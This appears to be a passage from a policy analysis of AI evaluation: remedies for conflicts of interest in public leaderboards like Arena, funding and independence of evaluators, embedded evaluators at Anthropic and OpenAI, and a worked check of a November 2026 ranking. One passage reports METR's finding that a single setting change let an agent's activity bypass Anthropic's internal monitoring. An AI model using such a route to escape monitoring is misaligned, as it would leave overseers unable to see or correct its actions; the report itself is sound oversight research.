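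The Gujarat rules also did little about missing reports. About 30% of plants under the new system submitted no audit in a given year, roughly the same share as under the old one. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the plants that submitted nothing under the old system included especially dirty ones. AI developers can likewise withhold bad private scores, so paying evaluators better wouldn't be enough without rules on publication.

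### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Distortion it would reduce | Main cost or gap | Who would probably resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing every private score | Lucky picks from many variants | Reveals unreleased models, unless the operator waits | Developers; operators that sell private tests |
| Limits on private variants | Lucky picks and selection for voters' tastes | Developers can choose their best variant elsewhere | Large developers; operators that sell private tests |
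| Pay that doesn't depend on results | Good scores in return for a fee | Unhappy customers can still leave | Few, since many operators already work this way |
| Pooled or public funding | Fear of losing a large customer | Someone has to set the fees and divide the money | Developers; governments short of money |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Few qualified evaluators | Developers; well-known evaluators |
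| Payment by users | Favours for developers | Fewer free results; some users want high scores too | Readers who now pay nothing |
| Repeat tests by outsiders | Favours, mistakes and poor quality control | Too expensive for small gaps | Operators with secret tests |
| Separating ranking from sales | Tests that suit customers or advertise other products | Removes income that pays for free rankings | Arena, Surge, Mercor and similar companies |

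Publishing private scores would expose best-of-N selection directly. Developers could reasonably object that the scores might reveal their plans to competitors. An operator could address this by delaying publication by six months, or by publishing only the number of variants so that readers could allow for luck.

Unlike publishing the number of variants, limiting it would also reduce selection for voters' tastes. Suppose a developer's variants differ in true Arena score by a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 1,000 votes. On average, the highest scorer of 27 variants would score about 46 points above the typical variant, and 35 of those points would last because voters do prefer it. With a limit of three variants, the lead would fall to about 19 points, of which 15 would last. But a limit would stop developers from using Arena to improve their models, and they could still use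 paid voters elsewhere to pick their most likeable version. For public entries, You-Rank-We-Rank would remove most of the benefit of luck without limiting how many models a developer enters.

Arena already charges for tests regardless of the score. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a stricter version for safety assessments, in which evaluators become eligible for payment only as they complete agreed stages of the work. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This would rule out paying assessors per flaw, as bounty programmes do. Bounties could still be used to find flaws, but someone with no financial stake in the number found would have to judge how safe the model was.

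Pooled funding would help most where an evaluator depends on a few large customers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would recruit the founding members and provide the first money. But a voluntary fund would leave evaluators dependent on its largest donors. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, likewise relies on Meta to top up the trust that pays for it, even after Meta put in $130 million.

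*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* therefore recommends compulsory fees, like those American public companies pay to support the body that oversees their auditors. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Developers could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but they couldn't pick a replacement. This is close to the Gujarat system. However, the evaluators would depend on the administrator, who might favour familiar organisations or fashionable risks.

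Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat because evaluators need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would mean evaluators repeat that work less often, but would also give them and the developers more time to become friendly.

Governments could run tests themselves instead of relying on testers paid by developers. The US standards agency NIST has launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A public agency doesn't need to sell anything to developers, but politicians can cut its budget.

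Separating ranking from sales would prevent more kinds of distortion than most of these remedies, but it would cost operators the most. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would make Surge and Mercor choose between selling data to a developer and ranking its models. Arena would have to give up most of its revenue or find someone else to run the public ranking. A cheaper option would let one company do both but give the ranking its own staff and budget. Since the financial crisis, US law has required a similar separation between rating agencies' analysts and sales staff. Separation within a company makes deliberate favours harder to arrange, but it doesn't address shared tastes or the company's need for large customers.

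### Standards and laws for independent evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, for independent tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what it requires. Evaluators need at least the freedom to put their own questions to a model, and ideally access to its inner workings. They also need enough time and computing power, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

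The Forum also says that evaluators who work inside a developer should, at minimum, avoid significant commercial ties with that developer and any payment that depends on the result, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Arena, Surge and Design Arena would struggle to meet the first condition for their main customers. They don't claim to follow it in their rankings, and a ranking described as "independent" may not meet it.

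Two state laws and a bill in Congress deal with AI evaluation, but they are mainly about safety, so none of them would do much to make a public ranking like Arena's more accurate. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official recognition but doesn't require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire a competent, financially independent outside auditor every year, but having the developer hire the auditor is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The bill in Congress would require assessments by licensed evaluators every six months.

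### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during training or while a company uses the model internally. Apollo itself tests models for deceptive behaviour.

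An early trial supports the argument. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. Someone who could only send questions to the finished model would have had little chance of finding this.

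METR's terms have since improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR drops the veto, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI described its terms for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research group) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

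| Assessment | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site to investigate an incident; no access to the model involved | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The internal report only | Veto and unlimited redaction; Anthropic used neither |
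| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | A separate agreed scope for each | No approval needed; OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays |

Even a short delay can make a report less useful. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a report that comes out two months late may describe a model that customers have already replaced.

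A right to block reports would do more damage, because it allows selective publication. Suppose evaluators find serious problems in four of ten assessments, and the developer blocks three of those four reports. Readers would see seven reports, only one of which (14%) described serious problems, although the true share was 40%. If evaluators could at least announce every assessment, readers would know that three reports were missing. Charnock and colleagues discuss such a compromise but prefer a guarantee that developers can't block findings. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months, with a statement of whether any redactions affect the conclusions.

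They also suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with a developer they have assessed. Both rules would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but would make assessments harder to staff because so few people have the skills.

Critics doubt that such evaluators can be independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. Gyges points to METR's small staff and its disclosure that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. More seriously, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Government bank examiners also work inside the companies they inspect, but a bank can't remove them for writing a critical report.

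This problem remains even if the evaluator takes no fee. Anthropic wants evaluators that don't depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator that needs its offices, computers and unreleased models depends on it operationally. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing or model access were at most partly independent. Those projects were very different from METR's work, but METR depends on Anthropic in a similar way.

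Removing METR would also damage Anthropic's credibility, because Anthropic publicly promised to let it in. An agreement could increase that damage by requiring the developer to announce and explain any loss of access, but this would still protect the evaluator less than a legal right to stay.

Deep access also makes an assessment harder for others to repeat. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Two embedded teams could occasionally examine the same system without seeing each other's results, which would work like the re-checks in Gujarat.

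Some embedded evaluators also have other interests. Apollo, for example, offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and might win customers by finding that developers' own monitoring is weak. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends a ban on selling remedies, which would stop Apollo from supplying Watcher to a developer it was assessing if Watcher counted as a remedy.

### Checking one published ranking

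*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. Public rankings often disclose less than that, but readers can still check a good deal. For example, Arena's text ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026 listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Neon third with 1513, Meta's Muse Wonder fourth with 1511, and the tenth model with 1501.

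1. Who paid? A place in the public ranking is free, but Arena sells tests to developers and doesn't publish a full list of its customers. A reader can't tell how much Google or Meta spent there, so the conflict of interest remains, without any evidence that it affected these scores.

2. What did the operator leave unpublished? Arena doesn't report how many private variants each developer tested. Suppose Google had picked Carbon from ten equally good variants after 1,000 votes each. Luck would have added about 17 points at first, but less than two once Carbon had 10,000 votes. That couldn't explain a 26-point lead, although choosing a version that suited voters' tastes might.

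3. How large is the error beside the gap? If each model had 10,000 votes, the 95% interval for the gap between any two would be about 10 points either way. Carbon's lead over the tenth model would then be between 16 and 36 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Neon could be anywhere from 12 points ahead of Muse Wonder to 8 points behind it. A reader should replace the 10,000 with the actual vote counts, or use the intervals that Arena publishes.

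4. Is the tested model the released one? Arena requires written confirmation from developers that want a score before release, but readers don't see it. They can compare the full model name in the ranking with the name of the version on sale, including any date or setting for how long the model thinks. If the names differ, the score may belong to another model, as it did with Llama 4 Maverick.

5. Does another method agree? Carbon also led Artificial Analysis's index in the first week of November, and that index uses fixed tests instead of votes. This makes it less likely that Carbon's position came only from pleasing voters. But the comparison is two weeks older than the ranking, so a reader should look up the index for the same week, and check where the tenth model stands as well.

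A company choosing between Carbon and the tenth model could reasonably try Carbon first. To choose between Neon and Muse Wonder, it should ignore their relative ranking and test both on a few hundred of its own tasks.
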